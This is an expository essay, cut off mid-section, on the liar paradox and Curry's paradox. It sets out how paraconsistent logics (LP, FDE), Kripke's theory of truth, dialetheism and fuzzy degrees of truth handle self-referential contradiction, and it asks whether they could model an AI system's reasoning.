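# Paraconsistent and fuzzy truth values as a way for reasoning systems to handle self-referential contradiction

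## The liar sentence and why one contradiction can ruin a theory

In classical logic, the system that university courses normally teach, every sentence is either true or false, never both, and a contradiction entails every sentence. A paraconsistent logic drops the rule about contradictions, so a set of statements can contain a contradiction without entailing everything else. A fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed both as ways of reasoning about sentences that refer to themselves and contradict themselves. The best known is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

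Tradition credits the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. If the sentence is true, then what it says is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it says is the case, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) points out that self-reference alone does not cause a contradiction: "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is false. The liar adds a claim about truth and a negation, and the three together produce a contradiction from assumptions that all seem reasonable.

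### The contradiction, line by line

A formal version needs a truth predicate, which is a word in a language that says of that language's own sentences that they are true. Write T⟨A⟩ for "the sentence A is true", where ⟨A⟩ is a name for A and does the work of quotation marks. The truth predicate should obey a rule that logicians call the T-schema:

T⟨A⟩ if and only if A, for every sentence A.

The logician Alfred Tarski made this rule the test of any adequate definition of truth. *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) uses the standard example that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Each instance of the rule is close to a platitude, so people are reluctant to give the rule up.

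Let L be a sentence equivalent to the claim that L is not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) names the rule behind every step of the following argument.

1. L if and only if not T⟨L⟩. (This is how L was chosen.)
2. T⟨L⟩ if and only if L. (T-schema)
3. Either T⟨L⟩ or not T⟨L⟩. (Excluded middle: every sentence holds or its negation does.)
4. Suppose T⟨L⟩. Then L, by line 2, and so not T⟨L⟩, by line 1. Hence T⟨L⟩ and not T⟨L⟩.
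5. Suppose not T⟨L⟩. Then L, by line 1, and so T⟨L⟩, by line 2. Hence T⟨L⟩ and not T⟨L⟩.
6. Both cases end the same way, so T⟨L⟩ and not T⟨L⟩.

Proposed solutions differ in where they stop this argument. Tarski's remedy blocks line 2 for L. Saul Kripke's 1975 construction leaves the liar without a truth value and gives up line 3. A paraconsistent logician can accept all six lines, including the conclusion, and reject only the next step in classical logic, which derives every sentence from a contradiction.

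Giving up line 3 alone does not block the contradiction, because it can be derived without excluded middle. Suppose that L is true. Then L is not true, so we reject the supposition and conclude that L is not true. But that is what L says, so L is true. A logic with truth-value gaps therefore also has to restrict the rule that lets us reject a supposition when it implies its own negation. The wording of the liar matters too. Someone can respond to "This sentence is false" by saying that it is neither true nor false. Giving the same response to "This sentence is not true" implies that the sentence is not true, which is what it says, so the contradiction returns.

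### Why a system that describes its own sentences has a liar

Forbidding sentences to mention themselves cannot keep the liar paradox out of ordinary language, because self-reference can happen by accident. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined someone who writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realizing that they are in room 101. Two speakers can also create the paradox together, if Max says that Agnes's claim is true and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true.

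In formal languages, arithmetic is enough. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to assign a code number to every formula, so that a statement about numbers can double as a statement about formulas. A result called the diagonal lemma then guarantees self-reference. For any property that a theory with basic arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that the theory proves "D if and only if D has the property". Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, gives the full proof, and its central idea fits into a few steps:

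- Take formulas with one blank in them. Writing a number into the blank is a mechanical operation, and arithmetic can describe it. Nothing prevents the number from being the formula's own code.
- Pick the property, here "not true". Let B be the formula "The sentence that results from writing ___ into the blank of formula number ___ is not true", with the same number going into both places.
- B has a code number of its own. Call it k, write k into B, and call the resulting sentence D.
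- D now reads: "The sentence that results from writing k into the blank of formula number k is not true." Formula number k is B, and writing k into B yields D. So D holds if and only if D is not true.

D refers to itself without using a word like "this". It describes a sentence by a recipe, and the recipe yields D. The construction works in any theory that can encode its own sentences, describe substitution into them and prove what the substitution produces. A reasoning system with those abilities cannot avoid self-referential sentences, although it can lack a truth predicate that obeys the T-schema. Arbital's *Diagonal lemma* applies the same recipe to "not provable" instead of "not true". The result is Gödel's sentence, which leads to a limit on what arithmetic can prove rather than a contradiction.

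### Tarski's theorem and the hierarchy of languages

The derivation and the lemma together give Tarski's theorem that any classical theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains the T-schema for all its own sentences is inconsistent. Tarski traced the inconsistency to two assumptions: that the language is "semantically closed", meaning that it has names for its own expressions and a truth predicate that applies to them, and that the ordinary laws of logic hold. Avoiding the inconsistency requires rejecting one of them. Tarski spent a single sentence on changing the logic, which he doubted anyone could do, and rejected semantically closed languages instead.

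Tarski's remedy is a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language has no truth predicate. The next language up, its metalanguage, has a predicate for truth in the bottom language. A third language has a predicate for truth in the first two, and so on. Nobody can form the liar sentence, because no sentence can attribute truth or untruth to a sentence on its own level. Tarski thought this was no real loss to science, since a scientific language does not need a predicate for its own truth.

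Kripke's best-known objection to the hierarchy uses a pair of statements about Watergate. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon says about it is false. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other, so the hierarchy cannot contain both. Yet the pair is normally harmless, and becomes paradoxical only if everything else Jones said is true and exactly half of Nixon's other statements are false. The wording alone therefore cannot show whether the pair is paradoxical, and a rule strict enough to exclude every possible liar sentence would also exclude many useful statements.

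Avoiding the word "true" does not help much either. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a knowledge predicate also leads to contradiction under four modest principles: what is known is true, that principle is itself known, the theorems of arithmetic are known, and whatever follows from known things is known. Together, these are weaker than the T-schema, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent that reasons classically about its own knowledge, in a language with arithmetic, cannot consistently hold all four.

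### From one contradiction to every sentence

In classical logic, a contradiction affects the whole theory, because a theory that proves both a sentence A and its negation can also prove any sentence B.

1. A. (premise)
2. Not A. (premise)
3. A or B. (from line 1, by disjunction introduction: an "or" sentence holds if one of its parts does)
4. B. (from lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism: one of the two holds, and it is not A)

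Logicians call this result explosion, and they call a theory trivial if it proves every sentence. If A is T⟨L⟩ and B is "1 = 0", the liar yields a proof that 1 = 0. A trivial theory is useless for answering questions because it proves each sentence and its negation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, and the Cologne School rejected it in the late fifteenth by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. Explosion became standard only when Boole, Frege, Russell and others made logic mathematical. Working mathematicians still don't use it to prove new results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats Mark Colyvan's 2008 observation that nobody had offered to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem at the time, by deriving a contradiction from the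 set of all sets that are not members of themselves and then applying explosion. This is evidence about practice, but a classical logician can reply that mathematicians reject the assumptions behind that contradiction, so they never reach line 3.

A logic that removes explosion from its list of rules must also reject line 3 or line 4, because together they let us derive explosion again. Logicians usually reject line 4, which uses disjunctive syllogism. If A could be both true and false, "A or B" would be true because A is true, and "not A" would be true because A is false, but B might still be false and not also true. Disjunctive syllogism would then lead from true premises to a false conclusion. LP, the Logic of Paradox, blocks the argument by rejecting this rule.

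Another option is to avoid combining premises from different sources. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski modelled a discussion in which one person asserts A and another denies it. His logic accepts both claims but does not join them, so line 4, which needs both, no longer follows. This suits disagreements between people, but a single sentence of the form "A and not A" still entails every sentence. The logic therefore does not help with the liar, whose derivation ends in a single sentence of that form.

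### Contradictions from inside and from outside

Jaśkowski's discussion and the liar are examples of two different problems, which people often treat as one.

A system that can refer to its own sentences can produce a contradiction even when all its data are true. Deriving the liar paradox takes only the T-schema, a little arithmetic and some rules of inference. Correcting the data or collecting more won't remove the contradiction, so any solution has to change the language, the principles of truth or the logic.

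Contradictory premises can also reach a system from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large database with inconsistent entries caused by operator mistakes or by combining several sources. Normally at least one entry is wrong, and removing it would fix the problem, but no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood, and a hidden contradiction can corrupt answers before anyone notices it. Scientific theories can also have contradictory premises. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had electrons orbiting without losing energy, while the electromagnetic theory it relied on required them to radiate. Physicists used the model productively without inferring whatever they liked from it.

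A method can succeed on one problem and fail on the other. Tarski's hierarchy blocks the liar paradox but doesn't help when a database lists two birth dates for one patient. Keeping data from different sources separate helps with the birth dates, but not with the liar.

### Tolerating contradictions, believing them, and grading truth

Adopting a paraconsistent logic means rejecting the rule that a contradiction entails every statement. People can do this without believing that any contradiction is true. Many who use these logics regard every contradiction as a human mistake and only want to limit the damage until someone finds it.

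Dialetheism is the further view that some contradictions are true, and the liar is its leading example. Graham Priest, its best-known defender, holds that the liar argument is sound and that L is both true and not true. Dialetheists need a paraconsistent logic to avoid having to accept every sentence, but people can use such a logic without being dialetheists. Objections to dialetheism are therefore not automatically objections to the logic, though critics often present them as such.

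Assigning the liar an intermediate degree of truth is instead meant to stop the contradiction from arising. Fuzzy logic grew out of the study of vague words such as "tall" and "huge", not the liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes its values as running from 0, totally false, to 1, totally true. A liar with a value in between is neither fully true nor fully false. Most fuzzy logics are not paraconsistent in their usual form. In Łukasiewicz logic, for instance, A and "not A" can never both be fully true, so the rule of explosion remains valid but never has fully true premises to apply to.

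Degrees of truth are easy to confuse with probabilities. *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes them with the example of a half-Irish mother. A man who knows that his mother had one Irish parent and one non-Irish parent might give "My mother was Irish" a degree of truth of 0.5, and no further document will change it. Another man knows nothing of his mother's origins and thinks it equally likely that she was wholly Irish or not Irish at all. His 0.5 is a degree of belief, and a birth certificate could move it to 0 or 1.

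The two numbers also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts. The simplest rules give "not A" the value 1 minus that of A, and "A and B" the smaller of the two values. For the first man, "She was Irish and she was not Irish" is then half true. For the second, it has probability 0, though each half has probability 0.5, while "She was Irish and she was Irish" has probability 0.5. No rule that uses only the probabilities of the two halves could give both answers. Dubois and Prade (2001), in *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, blame confusion between degrees of truth and degrees of belief for a long-running dispute in artificial intelligence. They show that a measure of belief forced to follow the fuzzy rules is at best a poor measure, and at worst reduces to plain true and false. So when a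 program assigns 0.5 to the liar sentence, we can't tell from the number alone whether it means that the sentence is half true or that its truth is unknown.

### What a model of an AI's reasoning could be

The claim that one of these logics is a workable model of an AI's reasoning can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim that reasoning systems should use a paraconsistent or fuzzy logic can mean that the logic is the right standard for an ideal reasoner. The relevant evidence is then mostly mathematical. It includes whether a theory of truth in that logic avoids triviality, which ordinary inferences the theory has to give up, and whether the liar comes back in a new form. The behavior of existing systems is barely relevant, just as common mistakes in addition are not evidence against arithmetic.

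Recommending a paraconsistent logic can mean that it is useful in software, for example in a program that answers queries from unreliable records. Nuel Belnap took a view of this sort in *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), proposing that "a certain four-valued logic should sometimes be used". He meant "should" as a norm and regarded a logic as a tool, which has to be compared with other tools. The evidence would therefore be that the program gives better answers than one that cleans its data first and then reasons classically, without needing too much time or computation.

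Or it can mean that the logic describes what a trained system, such as a language model, already does. Only experiments on such systems can support that claim. The simplest experiment is to give a model two contradictory premises and check whether it goes on to assert that 1 = 0. A model that does not has behaved as a paraconsistent logic requires, but this is weak evidence because a model that draws no inferences from the premises would also pass. A better test would use a case on which the logics disagree, such as whether the model still applies disjunctive syllogism to a sentence when it has accepted both the sentence and its negation.

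## Letting the liar be both true and false

LP, the Logic of Paradox, lets someone accept the contradiction at the end of the liar argument and go on reasoning. *The logic of paradox* (Priest, 1979) presents it as a small change to classical logic that lets a sentence have a third value, "both true and false". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Florencio Asenjo had proposed a paraconsistent logic with extra truth values in his 1954 dissertation. Jan Łukasiewicz and Stephen Kleene had used essentially the same truth tables, but they read the middle value as "undetermined".

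### Three values and a definition of validity

Write t for "true only", f for "false only" and b for "both". These are the tables for "not", "and" and "or":

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| t | f |
| b | b |
| f | t |

| A and B | B is t | B is b | B is f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is t | t | b | f |
| A is b | b | b | f |
| A is f | f | f | f |

| A or B | B is t | B is b | B is f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is t | t | t | t |
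| A is b | t | b | b |
| A is f | t | b | f |

The tables follow from the ordinary rules for these words, applied to truth and falsity separately. "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false. If A is b and B is f, then "A and B" has the value f, because B is false and not true.

A designated value is one that is good enough for assertion. In LP both t and b are designated, since a sentence with either value is at least true. An argument is valid if no assignment of values makes all its premises designated and leaves its conclusion undesignated. Classical logic uses the same definition of validity, with t as the only designated value.

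Explosion fails when A is b and B is f. "Not A" is then also b, so the premises A and "not A" are both designated, but the conclusion B is not. Disjunctive syllogism fails under the same assignment, because its premises, "A or B" and "not A", are both b.

In LP, "A and not A" has the value f when A is t or f, and b when A is b. Every contradiction is therefore false, though some are also true. This means "not (A and not A)" always has a designated value, so someone using LP can assert both the law of non-contradiction about the liar and the liar's contradiction.

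The liar sentence L is equivalent to "not T⟨L⟩", and T⟨L⟩ should have the same value as L, so L must have the same value as its negation. In the table for "not", only b (both true and false) meets this condition, so L is b. "T⟨L⟩ or not T⟨L⟩" and "T⟨L⟩ and not T⟨L⟩" are then also b, so the excluded middle step in the liar argument and the argument's conclusion are both assertible.

### Giving a language its own truth predicate, round by round

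That calculation covers only one sentence, but a language with a truth predicate has infinitely many. Many of them mention each other, and some combination might still force "1 = 0" to be designated. To rule this out, we need to give every sentence a value at once so that T⟨A⟩ always matches A.

*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) shows how a language can contain its own truth predicate if some sentences are neither true nor false (gaps), and the method can be adapted to sentences that are both (gluts). Kripke imagined teaching someone the word "true" by telling them to call a sentence true when they are willing to assert it and false when they are willing to deny it. At first the learner can evaluate only sentences that do not contain "true". Once they have evaluated those, they can apply "true" to them, which lets them evaluate some sentences that do contain the word, and the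 process repeats.

In the table, round 0 leaves "true" completely undefined, and each later round applies "true" using the values from the round before. A dash means "no value yet". The last two sentences in the table are the liar and the truth-teller, a sentence that says that it is itself true.

| Sentence | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: Snow is white. | true | true | true | true |
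| Q: P is true. | — | true | true | true |
| R: Q is not true. | — | — | false | false |
| S: Q is true or L is true. | — | — | true | true |
| L: L is not true. | — | — | — | — |
| H: H is true. | — | — | — | — |

S gets a value even though it mentions the liar, because an "or" sentence is true if one of its parts is true. L and H never get a value, because each could have one in a given round only if it had one in the round before, and neither had one in round 0.

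The method works because filling in a dash never changes a value already assigned. Kleene's tables give a compound sentence a value only when its known parts settle that value, whatever the unknown parts turn out to be. The lists of true and false sentences can therefore only grow. In the small example, round 3 repeats round 2, so the process stops. Kripke calls such a stopping point a fixed point. There, each sentence has the same status as the sentence that calls it true.

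A full language needs more rounds. For example, no finite round settles the claim that every sentence in the endless series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on is true. Kripke adds a round that comes after all the finite ones and combines their results, then continues from there. The process must stop because each round that changes anything settles more sentences, and the language has a fixed set of them. For the language of arithmetic, it stops at the first infinite ordinal (a number for counting beyond the finite) that no computer program can describe. The construction proves that suitable values exist, but no program could carry it out to the end.

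Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value in the smallest fixed point, the one reached by starting with "true" undefined. Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on the facts. Suppose that John Dean, Nixon's White House lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. In Tarski's hierarchy, at most one of these statements can apply to the other. In Kripke's construction, if Dean has also said something plainly true about Watergate, Nixon's statement becomes false in round 1. If everything else Nixon said about it was plainly false, Dean's statement then becomes true in round 2.

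The liar (L) and the truth-teller (H) are both ungrounded, but they differ when we start the process from a guess. Whether we start by calling H true or false, the next round confirms the guess, and the process goes on to another fixed point. With L, the next round reverses either guess. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that has no truth value in any fixed point. The liar is therefore paradoxical, while the truth-teller could consistently have either value, but nothing determines which.

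### From gaps to gluts

Replacing every remaining dash with b turns Kripke's smallest fixed point into a model for LP. The tables for the connectives stay the same, because LP's middle value combines with true and false just as Kleene's does. T⟨A⟩ still has the same value as A for every sentence A, including those that are now b. Kripke did not take this step himself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several logicians who developed versions of it, among them Priest, Albert Visser and Peter Woodruff, all in 1984.

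Replacing gaps with gluts makes every instance of the T-schema assertible in the LP model. Here "A if and only if B" means "(not A or B) and (not B or A)". If T⟨A⟩ and A are both t or both f, the biconditional is t. If they are both b, it is b, which is also designated. In Kripke's model, the liar's instance has no truth value, like the liar itself, so the schema does not hold in general, although T⟨A⟩ and A still entail each other.

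The LP model also shows that the liar's contradiction does not entail every sentence. Sentences about snow and numbers keep their classical values, so "1 = 0" is f. The designated sentences include the truths of arithmetic, every instance of the T-schema and the liar's contradiction, and by the definition of validity they cannot together entail an undesignated sentence such as "1 = 0". A theory with those principles is therefore inconsistent but not trivial. This proof covers the whole language, so it is much stronger evidence than a single example in which explosion fails. But it depends on defining "if" in terms of "not" and "or", and that "if" is too weak for many ordinary inferences, a problem discussed in the next section.

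Replacing every dash with b also makes the truth-teller, H, both true and false, though the T-schema doesn't require this. Other LP models start from a fixed point in which H is simply true or simply false. A cautious user of LP would assert only what holds in all models, which includes the liar's contradiction but not a contradiction about the truth-teller.

### Four values, and a tie between "both" and "neither"

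First Degree Entailment, or FDE, allows both gluts and gaps. Greg Restall's *First Degree Entailment, Symmetry and Paradox* explains it as classical logic without the assumption that each sentence has exactly one of the values true and false. A sentence may be only true (t), only false (f), both (b) or neither (n). FDE uses the rules for "not", "and" and "or" given above for LP. Forbidding gaps turns FDE into LP, forbidding gluts turns it into Kleene's logic, and forbidding both restores classical logic. Belnap proposed these four values for computers that receive conflicting or incomplete reports.

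The two middle values, b (both true and false) and n (neither), are easy to combine incorrectly. They are not halfway points between true and false, and combining them can produce t or f. Suppose A is b and B is n. "A and B" is false because A is false, and it is not true because B is not true, so its value is f. "A or B" is true because A is true, and it is not false because B is not false, so its value is t.

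In FDE, the liar can be either b or n. "Not" leaves both values unchanged, so either one solves the equation. Restall shows that if we swap b and n for the simplest sentences in any assignment, and leave t and f alone, every compound sentence that was t or f keeps its value, and every one that was b or n switches to the other. The logic of "not", "and" and "or" therefore gives no basis for choosing one reading of the liar over the other.

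The two descriptions of the liar are also equivalent, because each has the same value as L. "L is neither true nor false" means "not T⟨L⟩ and not T⟨not L⟩". The first half is L, and the second half has the same value as "not not L", which is L again. "L is both true and false" means "T⟨L⟩ and T⟨not L⟩", which also has the value of L because L and "not L" have the same value. Someone who believes in gluts can therefore assert both descriptions, while someone who believes in gaps can assert neither.

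Restall describes the disagreement over the liar in terms of which sentences people accept and reject, where rejecting a sentence does not mean accepting its negation. Someone who believes the liar is neither true nor false (a gap) rejects both it and its negation, while someone who believes it is both true and false (a glut) accepts both sentences. Like the gap theorist, someone undecided between these views asserts neither sentence, but they don't reject the liar.

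Any reason to prefer "both" has to come from outside the truth tables. One is the T-schema, which holds without exception only on the glut reading. Another is that a gap theorist cannot assert, in the language itself, that the liar is not true, since that sentence is the liar. Kripke accepts this limit, conceding that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." He describes "the liar is not true" as a remark that belongs to a later stage of language, when speakers reflect on how "true" got its meaning.

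### Priest's case for true contradictions

Priest accepts that the liar sentence is both true and false. In the preface to *In Contradiction* (Priest, 2006; first published 1987), he says he first wanted only a language that could describe the truth of its own sentences, and decided to let contradictions arise and give up explosion. By 1976 he had concluded that this made sense only if some contradictions are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Richard Routley coined the word "dialetheism" in 1981, inspired by a passage in which Wittgenstein compares the liar to a two-faced Janus, facing both truth and falsity.

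His shortest statement of the argument is a chapter in *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb, 2004). The T-schema is the most natural principle about truth, self-reference is unavoidable, and together they yield the liar and its negation. On the face of it, then, the liar is both true and false, and anyone who disagrees needs a reason. Priest then argues that the usual reasons for saying that no contradiction can be true are poor:

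- Some people hold that contradictions are meaningless. Priest replies that we understand them well enough to disagree with them, and that classical logicians cannot use this objection, since in their logic a contradiction entails everything.
- Others hold that a claim has meaning only if it rules something out. "Everything is true" rules out nothing, yet it is meaningful, because we know that it is false.
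- A third argument starts from the rule that "not A" is true exactly when A is not true. If A and "not A" were both true, A would be both true and not true, which is supposedly impossible. But that impossibility is what the argument was meant to establish.
- The last argument generalizes from ordinary cases, such as Socrates never being both seated and not seated. Priest compares this to the old principle that a whole is always larger than its parts, which people believed until mathematicians took infinite collections seriously.

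To show that some contradictions are true, Priest has to do more than answer objections, so he also compares theories. Consistency is only one virtue of a theory, and others can outweigh it. A careful flat-earther may have perfectly consistent beliefs and still be irrational, because protecting those beliefs takes so many special assumptions. Priest's theory of truth consists only of the T-schema. He argues that its consistent rivals are complicated, often rely on infinite hierarchies, and tend to face new versions of the paradox anyway.

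The comparison with Kripke's theory is the best part of the case for letting the liar be both true and false, but it favors Priest less than he suggests. The infinite sequence of rounds in Kripke's theory counts as a complication, but the proof that a T-schema theory in LP is not trivial uses a similar sequence. Priest can answer that this sequence is part of a proof about his theory, not part of the theory itself. But he also needs a "suitable" conditional for the T-schema, and finding one takes a good deal of extra logic.

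The comparison also won't persuade someone who thinks consistency outweighs every other consideration. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Berto quotes in *Absolute Contradiction, Dialetheism, and Revenge* (2014), held that nothing could be literally both true and false. He declined to defend this view because dialetheists questioned so much that he had no common ground to argue from.

Timothy Smiley raised a different objection in *Can Contradictions Be True?* (Smiley and Priest). A logic that tolerates A together with "~A" is interesting only if "~" means "not". If it meant "in Australia", to use his joking example, both could be true without contradiction. Priest's rules preserve much of ordinary negation, since "not A" is true exactly when A is false, and false exactly when A is true. They leave out the assumption that no sentence is both true and false. Whether that assumption is part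 of the meaning of "not" is close to the original question, and neither side can simply stipulate an answer.

Priest also gives an example without self-reference. A man walks out of a room, and for an instant his center of gravity is exactly in the plane of the doorway. By symmetry, he is either both in the room and not in it, or neither. But if he is neither, then he is not in the room and also not not in it, which is a contradiction too. This example supports true contradictions less strongly than the liar does, because people who allow degrees of truth can say that "He is in the room" is half true at that instant.

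Priest doubts that there is a general test for which contradictions, if any, are true. In a passage Berto quotes, Priest argues that we have no algorithm for deciding when to accept ordinary claims either, so we have to judge each contradiction on its merits.

### "Both" as a record of conflicting information

One can use LP and FDE without accepting, as Priest does, that some contradictions are true. The value b can mean that there is information both for and against a sentence. Priest's chapter allows for this reading. A paraconsistent logician must include assignments with gluts in the definition of validity, but these may represent fictions, hypothetical situations or inconsistent records instead of the world itself. On this view, explosion fails because people often have to reason from contradictory information and should not infer from it that 1 = 0.

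This reading fits a patient with two recorded birth dates better than it fits the liar. The value b describes the patient's conflicting records, and the patient still has only one birth date. The liar's contradiction does not come from faulty records, so someone who believes that no contradiction is true still has to say which step of the liar argument is wrong. While they look for it, LP stops the contradiction from implying every other sentence. That may be all a practical system needs, but it does not by itself solve the paradox.

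### A new liar for the value "both"

The wording "This sentence is not true" defeats the simple reply that the liar is neither true nor false. Philosophers call this kind of objection "revenge." The corresponding objection to gluts uses a sentence M: "This sentence is false and not also true."

If "true" in M is the ordinary truth predicate, the objection fails. M means "T⟨not M⟩ and not T⟨M⟩", and each half has the same value as "not M". So M has the same value as its own negation, which in the table must be b. M is false and not true, and it is also true. LP already contains contradictions of this kind, and the model built from Kripke's fixed point covers this one.

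But that defense reveals a problem with the words "not true". In LP, asserting that a sentence is not true doesn't rule out that it is also true. The liar even satisfies the description "true and not false", because "T⟨L⟩ and not T⟨not L⟩" has the value b and is therefore assertible. So a dialetheist can't distinguish ordinary truths from gluts by calling the former "true and not false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics such as Stewart Shapiro, Greg Littmann and Keith Simmons regard this as the counterpart of the gap theorist's difficulty.

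The obvious repair is a stronger expression, "just false", which is t when a sentence has the value f and is f otherwise. Now let N be the sentence "N is just false":

| If N has the value | then "N is just false" has the value |
|---|---|
| t | f |
| b | f |
| f | t |

The two columns should agree, but they differ in every row, so N cannot have any of LP's values, including b. Kripke's method does not help, because it needs connectives whose outputs keep their truth or falsity when their inputs gain more. "It is just false" fails this condition, since it changes from t to f when a sentence that was only false becomes true as well. Berto shows more generally that adding any operator that can be true of A only when A is not true at all restores a form of explosion, and a sentence like N then makes the theory trivial.

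Priest answers that a dialetheist can exclude a sentence without such an operator, by rejecting it. To reject A is to refuse to believe it, and to deny A is to express that refusal. Neither is the same as asserting "not A", since a dialetheist asserts the negation of the liar and accepts the liar too. But nobody can accept and reject the same sentence at once, just as, in Priest's comparison, nobody can both catch a bus and miss it. Because denial is something a speaker does with a sentence, not a part of the sentence, nobody can use it to build a new liar.

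This answer avoids triviality but limits what people can express. We can deny "The door is locked", but we can't put a denial inside a longer sentence such as "If it is just false that the door is locked, the alarm is off". Shapiro and Hartry Field both raise this objection. Another way to exclude A is to assert "If A, then everything is true", which can occur inside longer sentences. But this is far too strong for ordinary mistakes. Berto gives the example of a person who only wants to deny that Hartford is in Rhode Island. It also leads to Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then everything is true", and Priest has said that he doesn't want to take this approach.

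Berto proposes treating exclusion as a basic concept that we learn from experience, as when we see that an object can't be both green all over and red all over. He acknowledges that a formal theory with this concept still needs a proof that it is not trivial. Until someone supplies one, a reasoner using LP has to keep two separate lists, one of the sentences it rejects and one of the sentences whose negations it accepts. The liar belongs only on the second list, and "1 = 0" belongs on both.

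## What a contradiction-tolerant reasoner can no longer infer

LP stops the liar's contradiction from spreading by giving up disjunctive syllogism, the rule for inferring B from "A or B" and "not A". People mostly use that rule where no paradox is involved, as when a mechanic narrows down a fault or a mathematician rules out all the cases but one. The rule is invalid in LP even in those cases, because LP's definition of validity covers every assignment of values, including those on which A is both true and false.

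### Modus ponens and other rules about "if"

Disjunctive syllogism fails in LP when A is b (both true and false) and B is f (false only). The same values defeat modus ponens, the rule that takes A and "if A then B" to B. Classical logic treats "if A then B" as short for "not A or B", which logicians call the material conditional. If A is b and B is f, "not A or B" is b, so both premises are designated, or good enough to assert, and the conclusion is not. Other familiar rules about this conditional fail as well:

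| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Values that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B; not A | B | A is b, B is f |
| Modus ponens | if A then B; A | B | A is b, B is f |
| Modus tollens | if A then B; not B | not A | A is t, B is b |
| Chaining | if A then B; if B then C | if A then C | A is t, B is b, C is f |

In each case, one sentence supports one premise by being true and the other by being false.

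LP keeps every logical truth of classical logic. "If A and (if A then B), then B" is designated under every assignment, so someone using LP can always assert it. But without modus ponens, they can't use that sentence to infer B from A and "if A then B".

### A fault in the pump or the valve

Suppose a maintenance program has recorded two statements, "The fault is in the pump or the valve" and "The fault is not in the pump." A classical reasoner concludes that the fault is in the valve. In LP, the program can infer only that the fault is in the valve or is both in the pump and not in the pump. The classical conclusion doesn't follow because, of the five assignments that make both statements designated, one gives "The fault is in the pump" the value b and "The fault is in the valve" the value f.

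Whether this caution is sensible depends on where the first record came from. In one case, a vibration sensor reports a fault in the pump, the program infers "pump or valve" from that report alone, and a pressure test then clears the pump. There was never any evidence against the valve, so replacing it would be a mistake. The argument for explosion contains the same mistake, since it goes from A to "A or B" for an arbitrary B and then uses "not A" to infer B. In another case, fluid is leaking from a section of pipe that contains only the pump and the valve, and the test clears the pump. A faulty valve is then the obvious conclusion, but in LP it does not follow in either case.

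Adding a record that the information about the pump is consistent doesn't help. The natural wording is "The fault is not both in the pump and not in the pump", but in LP every sentence of this form is designated, even if "The fault is in the pump" is b. The new record excludes no assignments, so it allows no new conclusions.

### Curry's paradox

One response is to leave "not", "and" and "or" unchanged and add a new conditional that obeys modus ponens. Curry's paradox limits what this conditional can be. Smith (2010) recounts in *Curry's paradox, Lukasiewicz, and Field* that Haskell Curry published the original version of the paradox in 1942 to show that an early system of logic was inconsistent even without negation.

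Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 1 = 0". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists, as it does for the liar.

1. C if and only if (if T⟨C⟩ then 1 = 0). (the choice of C)
2. C if and only if (if C then 1 = 0). (T-schema, which lets us replace T⟨C⟩ with C)
3. If C, then if C then 1 = 0. (from line 2, left to right)
4. If C then 1 = 0. (from line 3, by contraction: "if A, then if A then B" gives "if A then B")
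5. C. (from line 4 and line 2, right to left, by modus ponens)
6. 1 = 0. (from lines 4 and 5, by modus ponens)

The argument contains no negation and doesn't go through a contradiction, so rejecting explosion doesn't block it. Any other sentence could replace "1 = 0", so a theory that allows every step is trivial. Smith quotes the philosopher Peter Geach, who concluded in 1955 that to keep the ordinary view of truth, "we must modify the elementary rules of inference relating to 'if'."

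The material conditional avoids the paradox in LP because it lacks modus ponens. Since "1 = 0" is f, C has the same value as "not C", which makes it b, like the liar. This conditional obeys contraction, because "not A or (not A or B)" always has the same value as "not A or B". To avoid the paradox, a conditional that obeys modus ponens has to violate contraction if the T-schema applies to sentences that contain it.

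### Using an assumption twice

Contraction is hard to give up because it follows from ordinary habits of proof. Smith derives it in a few lines:

1. If A, then if A then B. (premise)
2. A. (supposition)
3. If A then B. (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)
4. B. (from lines 3 and 2, by modus ponens)
5. If A then B. (conditional proof: supposing A led to B)

The argument uses the supposition in line 2 twice. A logic that keeps modus ponens and lacks contraction must therefore either ban the second use or restrict conditional proof in line 5.

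Banning a second use of the same premise makes sense when premises stand for things that people can use up. "If you insert a coin, then if you insert a coin, you get a coffee" describes a machine that charges two coins, and contraction would wrongly reduce the price to one. But using a fact in one step of a proof does not make it unavailable for the next, so the ban is harder to justify for a logic of truth.

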